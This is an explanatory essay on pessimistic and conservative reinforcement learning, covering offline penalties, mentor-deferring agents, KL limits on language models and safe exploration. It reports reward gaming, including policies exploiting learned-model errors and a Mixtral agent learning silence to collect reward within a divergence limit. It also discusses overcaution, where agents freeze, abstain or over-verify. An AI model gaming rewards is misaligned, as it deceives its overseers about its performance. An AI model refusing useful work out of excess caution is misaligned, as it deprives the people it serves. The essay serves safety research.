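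The avoidance can also last indefinitely. If the shortcut really is worth 7, the robot that subtracts one standard error gives up a point every night. Data from a hundred more nights on the shortcut would correct the mistake, but the robot will never collect it. An agent that can hand decisions to a mentor can overcome this avoidance by learning from what the mentor does.

The default action is usually whatever the record shows. For the cleaning robot, this means copying the older robot, which is a much better fallback than standing in the corridor, but only as good as the older robot was. When Kidambi and colleagues trained MOReL on data from a partly trained hopper, the resulting policy scored 3,642. A policy trained on the same amount of data from a hopper moving at random scored 2,354. For a simulated four-legged "ant", the scores were 3,663 and 1,001.

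The penalty may also give the agent a reason to make its surroundings look like the data it learned from, for instance by closing doors that were always shut in that data. This is an inference from the form of the penalty, not a measured result.

### Measured effects of too little and too much

The table shows scores on a common set of tests, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Half of each dataset comes from a fully trained policy and the other half from a much weaker one.

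| Simulated body | Copying the record | Learned model, no penalty | MOPO | MOReL | CQL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-cheetah | 35.8 | 9.7 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 62.4 |
| Hopper | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 | 111.0 |
| Walker | 6.4 | 7.6 | 44.6 | 95.6 | 98.7 |

MOPO's penalty helped in eleven of the twelve tests that Yu and colleagues ran, including the half-cheetah and the walker here. On the hopper, the exception, it more than halved the score, although the unpenalized scores varied widely between runs. Copying the record would have matched the expert. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert level even when the record contains expert behaviour. The cause is more likely to be MOPO's measure of uncertainty, or the weight on it, than pessimism itself, since MOReL and CQL are also pessimistic and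 did well on the same task.

In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) showed in one experiment that a policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal D failed when the penalty weight λ was too low or too high. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in the learned model by exploiting its errors, then collided with things or failed to walk when tested on the real dynamics. At 1.0 the robot walked, but at 2.0 and above it often stood in place or made small, useless movements.

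Li and colleagues also trained a policy on about an hour of data from the physical robot, and it got the robot to walk. The data came from a competent controller and contained no falls, so falling was unfamiliar and the penalty discouraged it. The penalty would also discourage a better way of walking if it were unfamiliar.

In *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes*, Guo (2026) uses a controlled simulation to measure how strongly a penalty for uncertainty steers an agent away from actions that are rare in its data. The agent chooses among four actions, one of which makes up only 3% of the data. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a standard deviation with each estimate, estimates the actions' values. Guo compared choosing the action with the highest estimate to choosing the one with the highest estimate minus 0.75 standard deviations,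 averaging the results over 30 runs.

With 30 recorded steps per task, the agent without the penalty chose the rare action 49.17% of the time, and the agent with it 23.21%. With 170 steps, the figures were 2.02% and 0.10%. The penalty also improved the average quality of the chosen actions, by 0.053 at 30 steps and 0.004 at 170. Both agents had learned from the same pessimistically trained estimates, so the comparison measures only the penalty's effect on the final choice of action.

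The rare action probably appealed to the agent because Guo's process defaults to a value of 0 wherever it has no data. The three common actions were typically worth between −0.2 and −0.3, so an action the agent knew nothing about looked better than those it knew. Guo also designed the rare action to be worse on average, at about −0.45, so avoiding it was the right choice. The experiment therefore gives no estimate of what the same penalty would lose if the rare action were the best one.

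CQL's formula gives some idea of that loss. Ignoring sampling error, CQL lowers the estimated value of a policy that always takes one action by α(1/p − 1) per step, where p is the action's share of the data in that state. The penalty is α for an action with a 50% share and about 32α for one with a 3% share. Because it depends on the share rather than the count, an action with 30,000 examples can be penalized as much as one with 30 at the same α. This fits a result in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where CQL's performance on two tasks fell as the proportion of random behaviour in the data rose.

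### Setting the weight

The theoretical weights are little help in practice, because they assume an uncertainty measure that never understates the error. Yu and colleagues advise a larger λ if the measure understates the error and a smaller one if it overstates it, but the designer usually doesn't know which it does. Guo similarly cautions that subtracting 0.75 standard deviations is a decision rule, and that it gives a valid lower bound only under further statistical assumptions.

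Kumar and colleagues adjust α automatically during training in their continuous-control tasks, and they prove that the α needed for a low estimate shrinks as the record grows. Li and colleagues expect λ to need tuning for each task. They found that 1.0 was right and 2.0 too high by testing the finished policies outside the learned model. A designer who turned to offline learning because such tests are dangerous cannot easily do the same. Scores inside the model are misleading, because policies with too small a penalty looked excellent there.

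### Reward models for language models

Training a language model against a learned reward model raises the same problem, because the reward model is learned from a limited set of human judgements. The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model from the first section subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward, as MOPO does. Another approach is to train several reward models and use the lowest score, or the average score minus a penalty for their disagreement.

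CQL's comparison with ensembles is a reason for caution here, because several reward models trained on the same judgements can all overrate the same bad answer. The hopper figures do not carry over, because those networks were estimating long-run rewards, where errors compound. Too large a penalty would presumably keep the language model close to the kinds of answer people had already rated, so it would miss better ones. The cleaning robot is limited to its old log, but here a developer can pay people to rate the unfamiliar answers and then retrain the reward model.

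## Planning for the worst case and asking a mentor

An agent that learns from a fixed record can avoid a good option indefinitely. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter address this by giving a pessimistic agent a mentor. The agent can let the mentor choose the action on any step, and it learns from the result.

### How the agent chooses

The agent starts with a possibly infinite list of *world-models*, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. It gives each model a starting probability and updates that probability using Bayes' rule. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true model is on the list, but not that situations recur or that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

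At each step, the agent ranks the models by probability and keeps them, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. It then calculates each policy's expected reward in each of the models it kept, and picks the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest.

Suppose a laboratory opens in the building where the cleaning robot works. The robot has four world-models, with invented values on a scale from 0 to 1:

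| World-model | Probability | Clean the offices | Clean the laboratory | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The laboratory is an ordinary room | 80% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cleaning the laboratory spoils experiments | 15% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| All reward stops if the robot enters the laboratory | 4% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| All reward stops tonight, whatever the robot does | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximized expected reward would clean the laboratory, which is worth 0.75 on average, compared with 0.59 for the offices. A pessimistic robot with β = 0.75 would also clean the laboratory, because it keeps only the first model. At β = 0.9 it keeps two models, so the laboratory's worst case drops to 0.2 and the robot cleans the offices. At β = 0.97 it keeps three models and still cleans the offices.

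To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws a world-model and a model of the mentor's behavior at random, according to its beliefs. It then calculates how much reward the modeled mentor would get in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor takes over for that step.

For example, the robot with β = 0.97 might draw the first world-model and a mentor who would clean the laboratory. The mentor would earn 0.9, which is 0.3 more than the robot's worst-case value of 0.6. If the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the robot asks with probability 15%. If the mentor then cleans the laboratory and reward keeps coming, the third model is wrong and the robot can discard it.

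### The zero condition

At β = 0.995 the robot keeps all four models, and every option has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter call this the *zero condition*, and when it holds, the agent always hands the decision to the mentor.

Waiting is also worth zero in the worst case, so the objective gives the robot no reason to prefer it to any other action. When its options tie at zero, the robot defaults to asking the mentor for help. If the designer had made waiting the default instead, the robot would do nothing for as long as a model like the fourth stayed in the set.

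For this to work, the rewards the agent actually receives must stay above some fixed positive minimum. Cohen and Hutter prove that the zero condition then occurs only finitely many times. They also prove that the probability of asking falls to zero over time, and that the value of the agent's policy ends up at least as high as the mentor's.

The agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, though heads earns 1 and tails only 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

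### Never being the first to cause something

The main safety result concerns any event E that has not happened yet. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time on its own is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

Here μ is the true world-model and w(μ) is the agent's starting belief in it. The proof uses an imaginary second model, μ_E, which matches μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever after. The constant c_E is the ratio of the agent's starting belief in μ_E to its starting belief in μ.

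Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so the ratio stays at c_E. If β is high enough, μ_E therefore stays in the retained set, and any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks an action with a higher worst-case value, or hands over to the mentor if there is none. The remaining risk is that misleading evidence pushes the agent's belief in the true model too low, and Cohen and Hutter bound the probability of that.

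The designer doesn't have to define E or even think of it. The agent's list only has to include models complex enough to compute whether E has happened. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Cohen's post about the paper gives "Everyone is probably about to be dead" as an example of E.

The denominator c_E · w(μ) is the agent's starting belief in μ_E. If that belief is one in a million and the designer wants 99% assurance, β has to be 0.99999999. With the same starting belief and β = 0.99, the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while before the agent starts making its own decisions, which should raise the agent's belief in the true model.

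A corollary of the same proof is that, with the same probability, causing E doesn't help the agent get reward, because the agent's worst-case value afterwards is zero. If nobody has ever set off the building's fire alarm, a sufficiently pessimistic robot gains nothing by using it to empty the offices. This removes one kind of legibility incentive. The corollary would no longer apply to the alarm once the mentor had held a fire drill, because setting it off would then have a precedent.

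### How much pessimism is useful

The proof doesn't depend on E being bad, so it also applies to harmless unprecedented events, such as using a new mop or taking a new, quicker route through the building. A β high enough to rule out a catastrophe also rules out any of these events if the robot initially gives that event's version of μ_E at least as much belief. In that case, the robot has to wait for the mentor to try the new mop first.

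Cohen writes that it isn't clear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, replying to the post, suggests that such an agent might always defer to its mentor. The theorem rules out deferring on every step forever, but the agent could still defer for longer than anyone would want to wait.

The results also don't limit the total number of questions. For example, if the agent asked with probability 1/t on step t, that probability would fall to zero, but the agent would still ask infinitely many questions. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for environments this general, apart from bounds on prediction error. Their agent requires far too much computation to build, and Cohen warns that the safety results might not hold for practical approximations.

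The guarantee covers only the agent's own actions, so it doesn't prevent the mentor from causing a disaster. If the mentor does cause one, that also sets a precedent for it.

Even so, this pessimism is milder than that of some earlier designs. Cohen and Hutter cite a 1994 method by Heger that maximizes the worst possible return, and a 2003 experiment by Gaskett, who found that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Heger's agent assumes the worst about chance itself, so it would avoid a staircase if there were any possibility of falling, even if it knew the exact odds. Cohen and Hutter's agent averages over chance within each model and assumes the worst only about which model is true, so more evidence can make it less cautious.

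### The worst case over reward functions

An agent can also be unsure what its designer wants. In *inverse reward design*, the method behind the lava example in the first section, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot consider many reward functions that its designer, Alice, might have meant. The robot assumes that the better a function would have served Alice's true aims in training, the more likely she was to write it.

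The robot then draws a sample of candidates and plans for the worst of them. It can judge a whole route by the one candidate that scores it lowest, or judge each step by the candidate that scores that step lowest. The second approach is more pessimistic because it can use different candidates for different parts of the route. It was also much more reliable in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests. They suspect this is because their samples were small, so a single candidate rarely captured the danger of every type of terrain.

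The method also helps when the robot's sensors disagree. In one test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, although the two had always agreed in training. The pessimistic robot went to a target that both sensors recognized.

Whether standing still looks safe depends on what the robot compares it with. Suppose the cleaning robot finds a new kind of carpet, and has two candidate reward functions. The table gives rewards relative to waiting:

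| | Wait | Clean the new carpet | A normal night's work in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice wants delicate carpets left alone | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Alice wants every floor clean | 0 | 5 | 6 |

With waiting as the zero point, the worst case is 0 for waiting and −1 for cleaning, so the robot waits. If a normal night's work is the zero point instead, waiting scores −1 under the first candidate and −6 under the second, while cleaning scores −2 and −1. The worst case is now −6 for waiting and −2 for cleaning, so the robot cleans, even though its beliefs haven't changed.

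Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the training comparison did best in their tests because the new maps usually still had a route like those in training, so the robot had something familiar to aim for. A third option is to compare each route with every other available route under the same candidate.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the method's aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little between candidate reward functions. This can be more cautious than planning for the worst case. A worst-case planner would prefer an action worth 5 under one candidate and 50 under another to an action worth 4 under both, but a method that avoids variation might choose the second.

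Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to fixing misspecified rewards. The cleaning robot would need to ask only one question, about the carpet, which raises the issue of how many questions an agent needs to ask in general.

### How often an agent has to ask

Learning theorists measure an agent's performance by its *regret*, the gap between what it achieves and what a reference policy, here the mentor's, would have achieved. A good agent's regret per step should fall to zero over time, and so should the share of steps on which it asks the mentor.

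Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) set a stricter standard for agents that could cause a catastrophe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and the agent tries to maximize the probability of avoiding it on every step. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout minus its own. The standard requires total regret, not just the average per step, to fall to zero as the number of steps grows. They prove that in general no agent can meet this standard if the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help also falls to zero. Catastrophe can then become almost certain, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

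Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, and the right action in one section gives no clue about any other. With 10,000 sections, a million steps, and only 1,000 questions, the agent has to guess in at least 90% of the sections. If the steepness parameter in their construction is 1, a wrong guess carries at most a 1-in-20,000 chance of catastrophe. But the risk accumulates, and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for all million steps is about 1 in 77,000 at best.

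The agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. Plaut and colleagues also assume *local generalization*, which means that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation loses at most an amount proportional to the difference between the two situations. Their agent follows a standard learning algorithm, occasionally asks at random, and asks whenever its chosen action has no precedent in a similar situation. As the number of steps T grows, both the total extra chance of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks fall to zero.

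That share can fall very slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on it is

T^(−1/(4n + 2))

where n is the number of features that describe a situation. With one feature, the bound reaches 1% after 10¹² steps. With ten, it takes 10⁸⁴. A real agent might ask much less often than this upper limit, but the theorem doesn't promise that it will. An agent that needs this much help has overinvested in verification in a new way, by using up its mentor's time.

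*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward when actions can have permanent effects. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and then follows their own path, so an agent that takes the wrong door in the "Heaven or Hell" problem is penalized for every step it spends in Hell.

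Cohen and Hutter's performance guarantee is weaker on this point, because it compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from wherever the agent has ended up. Once both are in Hell, the agent matches the mentor easily, so they need a separate safety theorem to show that the agent stays out of Hell. However, their agent doesn't need a measure of how similar two situations are.

Plaut and colleagues also discuss a 2019 result by Kosoy, in which the agent can eventually do as well as possible even if its mentor does not. The mentor must take only safe actions and sometimes take the best one. Kosoy assumes finitely many states and hypotheses, whereas Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states.

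Recognizing an unfamiliar situation is hard in practice. Plaut describes experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent had learned to collect a coin always placed at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand over to an expert for the rest of the level. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than deciding at random, at the start of the level, whether to ask for help.

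Two simpler rules did best. Under one, the agent asked for help when its preferred action had a low probability. Under the other, it asked with a fixed probability on every step, so it was more likely to get help the longer it went without finding the coin. Plaut points out that the second rule works only because running to the wall does no harm.

### When there is nobody to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent with no mentor. At each step, the agent either follows a policy it learned earlier or abstains. If it abstains, it earns zero and learns nothing. If it acts, it earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the possible loss grows with the distance from familiar situations.

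They prove that if every situation is far enough from familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that its regret per step falls to zero. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps and the policy would earn either 1 or −999 points each time it acts. If the agent tries the policy once, it could lose 999 points, and if it never tries, it could miss out on 1,000.

Liaw and Plaut conclude that the agent should always abstain. Their theorem alone doesn't establish this, because it treats missing out on 1,000 points and losing 1,000 points in a disaster as equal failures. The case for abstaining depends on the view that disasters are worse than missed opportunities, which is reasonable for surgery but doubtful for vacuuming. Liaw and Plaut also show that the agent can learn if some situations are familiar enough for it to start with.

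### Staying close to a model of the mentor

Asking less often is easier if the agent can predict what the mentor would do. Language-model developers use a related idea. They train a base model to predict human text, then train it further to earn reward while penalizing it for moving too far from the base model. They usually measure this distance with the *KL divergence*, which is roughly how much evidence an agent's actions give that they came from the agent and not from the base model.

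*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can fail. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor can't rule out actions that the humans it learned from would never take, so it gives them some probability. An agent seeking reward can then make those actions much more likely without diverging much from the predictor.

The proof resembles the one for Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem, but here the construction works against the designer. For every model of the humans, there is a slightly longer program that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then starts maximizing reward. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two, so the predictor always assigns the second some probability. If the event is simple to describe, an agent can switch to nearly maximal reward-seeking after it and remain fairly close to the predictor.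 More training data barely helps, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this using the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent learned to say nothing, so that the student would say nothing either. It used most of its allowed divergence from the base model at the start of the conversation, because once silence was established, the base model predicted more silence.

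The smaller of the two limits on how far the agent could move from the base model was 10 nats per conversation, enough for the agent to always do something the base model would do in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who behaves like the agent's. If they are right, the agent stayed within the limit but moved further than that from how real people behave. Another language model compared transcripts and picked the base model's teacher over this agent's 84.7% of the time, and 88.7% of the time when the limit was 20 nats. The experiment does not test the claim that strategies earning nearly maximal reward are simple to describe.

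Their proposed solution is a pessimistic predictor. It keeps several plausible models of the mentor and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models of the cleaning robot's mentor give these probabilities:

| | Clean | Wait | Sound the alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lowest | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |

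The lowest figures add up to 0.7, and the predictor asks for help the remaining 30% of the time. As long as the true model of the mentor is among those the predictor keeps, it never overstates how likely the mentor is to do something. An agent that stays close to this predictor is therefore at least as close to the mentor. If the mentor would never sound the alarm, the agent can't sound it under any finite limit on divergence.

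If the models disagree enough, every action gets a probability of zero and the agent can only ask. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubes of the predictor's probabilities of asking have a finite sum. Those probabilities must therefore approach zero, but the predictor can still ask many questions. For example, a probability of 1/√t on step t would meet this condition and lead to about 2,000 questions in the first million steps, with more after that.

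Nobody has yet built a practical version. An ensemble of networks might approximate the set of models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend using an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

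## Exploring only where safety has been certified

An agent with no mentor can still learn safely by exploring outwards from states that its designer already knows are safe. In research on *safe exploration*, these states form a small *safe set*. The agent starts by taking measurements within this set, and it may enter a new state only when even a low estimate of that state's safety is above a threshold.

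*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for choosing settings when a bad setting could do harm. One of the tests involved therapeutic stimulation of the spinal cord. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) introduced SafeMDP, which extends the approach to agents that have to move from one state to the next.

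### How one measurement certifies its neighbours

If safety could change abruptly, measuring one state would give no information about the next, and the agent could never leave its starting point. These methods therefore assume that safety changes smoothly. Moving a distance d can change it by at most L × d, where L is the *Lipschitz constant*. If the agent is confident that the safety of state s′ is at least l(s′), it can add a state s to the safe set when

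l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h

where h is the threshold.

Suppose the cleaning robot has to cross a damp corridor. It could slide out of control on any tile with a grip below 5, and grip changes by at most 1 from one tile to the next. The robot knows only that tile 0 is safe. The true values are:

| Tile | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grip | 8.0 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 7.4 |

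Each reading has a margin of error of 0.5, and for simplicity every reading equals the true value. One reading at tile 0 gives a lower bound of 7.5 on the grip there. The grip must then be at least 6.5 on tile 1 and 5.5 on tile 2, so the robot can enter both. It could be as low as 4.5 on tile 3, so the robot has to stay off that tile for now. A reading at tile 2 gives a lower bound of 6.5 there, which certifies tile 3.

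At tile 3 the lower bound is 5.7, which guarantees only 4.7 on tile 4. The robot can average seven independent readings to shrink the margin to about 0.19, just enough to certify tile 4.

The robot can't get past tile 4. Every tile in the corridor is safe, but the robot can't certify the rest. More readings won't help, because even a perfect measurement at tile 4 would guarantee a grip of only 4.9 on tile 5. The obstacle is now the assumption about how fast grip can change. If the designer knew that grip never changes by more than 0.8 per tile, which is true of this corridor, 25 readings at tile 4 would certify tile 5, and the robot could eventually reach the far end.

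SafeOpt and SafeMDP get their bounds from a Gaussian process, the method Guo used to put a standard deviation on each estimate. The bounds can be wrong, so although the rule strictly limits where the agent may go, it guarantees safety only with a chosen probability. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) classifies this kind of guarantee as weaker than a constraint that always holds and stronger than a penalty that only discourages violations.

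### Keeping a way back

A state can be safe in itself but impossible for the agent to leave. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare this to skiing into a valley that has no lift. They define an agent as safe if, when someone recalls it at a random moment, it can return to its starting point with at least a chosen probability.

The agent also has to know which way to go. In one of the paper's examples, two maps are equally likely, each with a different route home. The agent is certain that a way back exists but has an even chance of taking the wrong route.

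Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any plan meets their standard is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. Their program checks a stricter condition that is easier to compute, so it rejects some plans that are safe enough. In one small test, it overestimated the chance of failure by a factor of two.

They also simulated a rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps, and scored it on how much it learned about the terrain. With no safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. Requiring a 98% chance of return raised the score to 7,680, and weaker requirements raised it further, to 12,660 at 90% and 35,975 at 70%. Some caution therefore helped the rover explore, but at 100% safe exploration was impossible and the rover was left with nothing it could do, like the cleaning robot that had to bring its doubt down to zero.

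SafeMDP simplifies the problem by assuming that the agent knows exactly where each move leads and is unsure only about safety. The agent can enter a state if the state is certified and the agent can both reach it and return from it through certified states. In a simulation on a smaller patch of Mars, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the ground the rover could safely reach. Without the return condition, the rover quickly trapped itself.

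### Where the safe set stops growing

Some safe ground near the crater's edge stayed out of bounds in that simulation because the model needed more data to certify it. Turchetta and colleagues also set the slope limit at 25° to be careful, although the rover could climb slopes of 30°.

Their theorem calls for far more caution than that. It guarantees that, with high probability, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state and eventually certifies everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. To get this guarantee, the agent must use lower bounds that lie √β standard deviations below its estimates, with

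β = 2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ)

Here B limits how rough the safety function can be, γ is the most information that t measurements could provide, and δ is the accepted probability of ever entering an unsafe state. For the hundredth measurement, with δ at 5% and γ at only 1, the bound is more than 360 standard deviations below the estimate. An agent using it might not leave its starting set in any reasonable time. In the experiments, Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, which puts the bound about 1.4 standard deviations below the estimate. The rover then explored well, but the theorem no longer applied.

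This gap between proof and practice is common. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows numerically that the shortcuts people use when running SafeOpt can undermine its safety guarantee. It proposes an alternative whose safety depends on the Lipschitz constant, which designers often don't know either.

Overestimating the constant is safe but makes the agent overly cautious. The constant has to cover the steepest part of the safety function, so one steep region makes the agent cautious everywhere. In tests for *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (2022), the function was much steeper at the edge of the search space than in the safe regions, and SafeOpt got stuck at points with poor results. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which applies these methods to mobile networks, warns that a poorly chosen starting set combined with cautious settings can keep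 the algorithm from ever leaving that set.

A real hazard can also separate two safe regions. In an example from *BOATS* (2024), settings from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15 were safe, and the best setting was 14. SafeOpt started in the lower region and found the best setting there, but never reached 14. It could have moved straight to 14, but couldn't certify that setting as safe because certification spreads only from neighbour to neighbour, and the settings in between were unsafe.

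*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco et al., 2021) presents a way across such gaps for robots that can interrupt a trial. The robot first learns which backup controllers can rescue it, and from which states. It then tries a setting it hasn't certified, and switches to a backup if it approaches the edge of the states it can recover from. If it never needs to switch, it has found a new safe setting and can explore around it.

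Under suitable assumptions, this method finds the best safe setting overall with high probability. Baumann and colleagues tested it on a Furuta pendulum, a pendulum mounted on a rotating arm. The method works only if danger builds up slowly enough for the robot to switch to a backup controller before damage occurs.

### Certifying more than the task needs

Suppose the only dirt in the corridor is on tile 2, which the robot certified with one reading. A robot that has to map the whole safe set before starting work would still take seven readings at tile 3 and then 26 at tile 4, stopping only when even its most optimistic estimate ruled out certifying tile 5. These extra readings would not change how it cleans tile 2.

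According to *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), SafeOpt tests the setting with the most uncertain performance among those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set. SafeMDP has no reward to maximize, so it only tries to enlarge the set. It stops once the uncertainty about the safety of each state that could still enlarge the set is within a tolerance ε. The theoretical limit on the number of measurements grows with the size of the reachable region and with 1/ε², so halving the tolerance at least quadruples the limit.

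According to *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), a purely exploratory algorithm samples near the border of the safe set until the set stops growing, then reduces uncertainty on the border to very low values before sampling the interior. An algorithm that only searches for the best setting can stay inside the current safe set for a long time and miss a better setting just beyond it. The paper's method therefore alternates between the two approaches.

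Certifying everything can be sensible if the agent will use the map for many later tasks, or if the map itself is the goal. The controller in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) seeks out uncertain states to learn how a process behaves, and a safety layer screens its choices. With the same objective, the cleaning robot would go to the least familiar corner it could safely enter, whether or not the corner was dirty.

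### Checking only what matters for the goal

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents GoOSE, a method that chooses what to check based on the agent's goal. GoOSE works alongside an ordinary algorithm that ignores safety. It keeps a pessimistic set of states it has certified as safe and a larger, optimistic set of states it hasn't ruled out. The ordinary algorithm suggests a target from the optimistic set. If the target is already certified, the agent goes there. Otherwise, the agent takes measurements inside the certified set that could help certify a path to the target. It continues until GoOSE has certified the target or established that it can't. If it can't, GoOSE requests another target.

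In 800 simulated worlds, GoOSE needed about 40% as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a safe path to a goal. In 64 tasks on Martian terrain, it needed 30% as many, and its travel cost was 12.7% of SafeMDP's. The comparison somewhat favors GoOSE, because SafeMDP can't take a goal into account. An earlier method by Wachi and others had a travel cost 0.7% of SafeMDP's, but it isn't guaranteed to find a path when one exists.

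GoOSE reduces unnecessary checking, but it doesn't enlarge the region an agent can certify. The robot in the corridor would still stop at tile 4 if its goal were on tile 7. In the worst case, when reaching the goal requires certifying everything, GoOSE has the same limit on measurements as SafeMDP.

Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study an agent that earns reward in many places and has no single destination. The agent first expands the set of states it has certified as safe, then collects reward inside that set, so it must decide when to switch. At each stage, it assumes that every uncertified state that might be safe is safe and gives the highest plausible reward, while every certified state gives the lowest. If the best plan under these assumptions stays inside the certified set, certifying more states wouldn't improve the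 plan, and the agent stops checking.

For example, suppose the cleaning robot has certified a room worth at least 6 points. If an uncertified room could be worth at most 5, the robot can stop checking. If it could be worth 9, the robot has to continue under this test, even if the room is probably unsafe. A more practical version multiplies the 9 points by the chance that the room is safe. If that chance is 40%, the room counts for only 3.6 points, so the robot stops. But this version comes without the proof that the agent's final plan is nearly optimal.

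Wachi and Sui compared the methods on simulated Martian terrain. A score of 1 is what the agent would earn if it knew all the rewards and dangers from the start:

| Method | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |
| Certify everything, then collect reward | 0.49 |
| Earlier method by Wachi and others | 0.59 |
| Stop when more certificates can't help | 0.78 |
| Stop when more certificates probably won't help | 0.81 |

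Stopping early raised the reward by more than half compared with certifying everything first, and none of the agents in this test took an unsafe action. The agent that certified everything first spent time certifying more than it needed to do well.

### When the robot can slip

SafeMDP and GoOSE assume that every move goes as planned, but a rover on sand may skid onto ground it hasn't certified. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends GoOSE to moves with random outcomes. Before the robot heads for a state, every other state it might land in must be certified and must leave it a way back, even if it slips again while returning.

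In 80 trials, a simulated ground robot whose moves went as intended only 35% of the time always reached its goal without entering unsafe ground. A version of GoOSE that could check its next intended position and replan succeeded in 35% of trials and entered unsafe ground in the other 65%.

Checking every possible landing place and route home is too demanding in a continuous space, so there Shinde and colleagues drop the requirement for a way back. They also tried loosening the confidence bound by 1% each time the robot ran out of useful places to measure, down to a fixed minimum. Each method had 425 runs:

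| Method | Reached the goal | Entered unsafe ground | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoOSE, adapted | 41.8% | 49.8% | 8.4% |
| GoOSE, loosened when stuck | 48.24% | 51.29% | 0.47% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.35% | 6.82% | 22.83% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, loosened when stuck | 88.47% | 9.88% | 1.65% |

In almost a quarter of its runs without loosening, the Safe Stochastic Explorer stayed safe but did not succeed. Shinde and colleagues blame most of its failures and violations on poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process.

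Loosening the bound added about six successes for every extra violation. If a run with neither is worth nothing, loosening is worthwhile only when a violation is less than about six times as bad as a success is good. In the worked model, injuring someone was 100 times as bad as cleaning an office was good. At that ratio, even the version without loosening would do worse than a robot that never left its starting point.

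Another weakness of the loosening rule is that it lowers the standard of evidence because the robot is stuck, even though the ground is no safer. Shinde and colleagues suggest that the robot could instead report the trade-off to a person before moving, which would make that person a kind of mentor.

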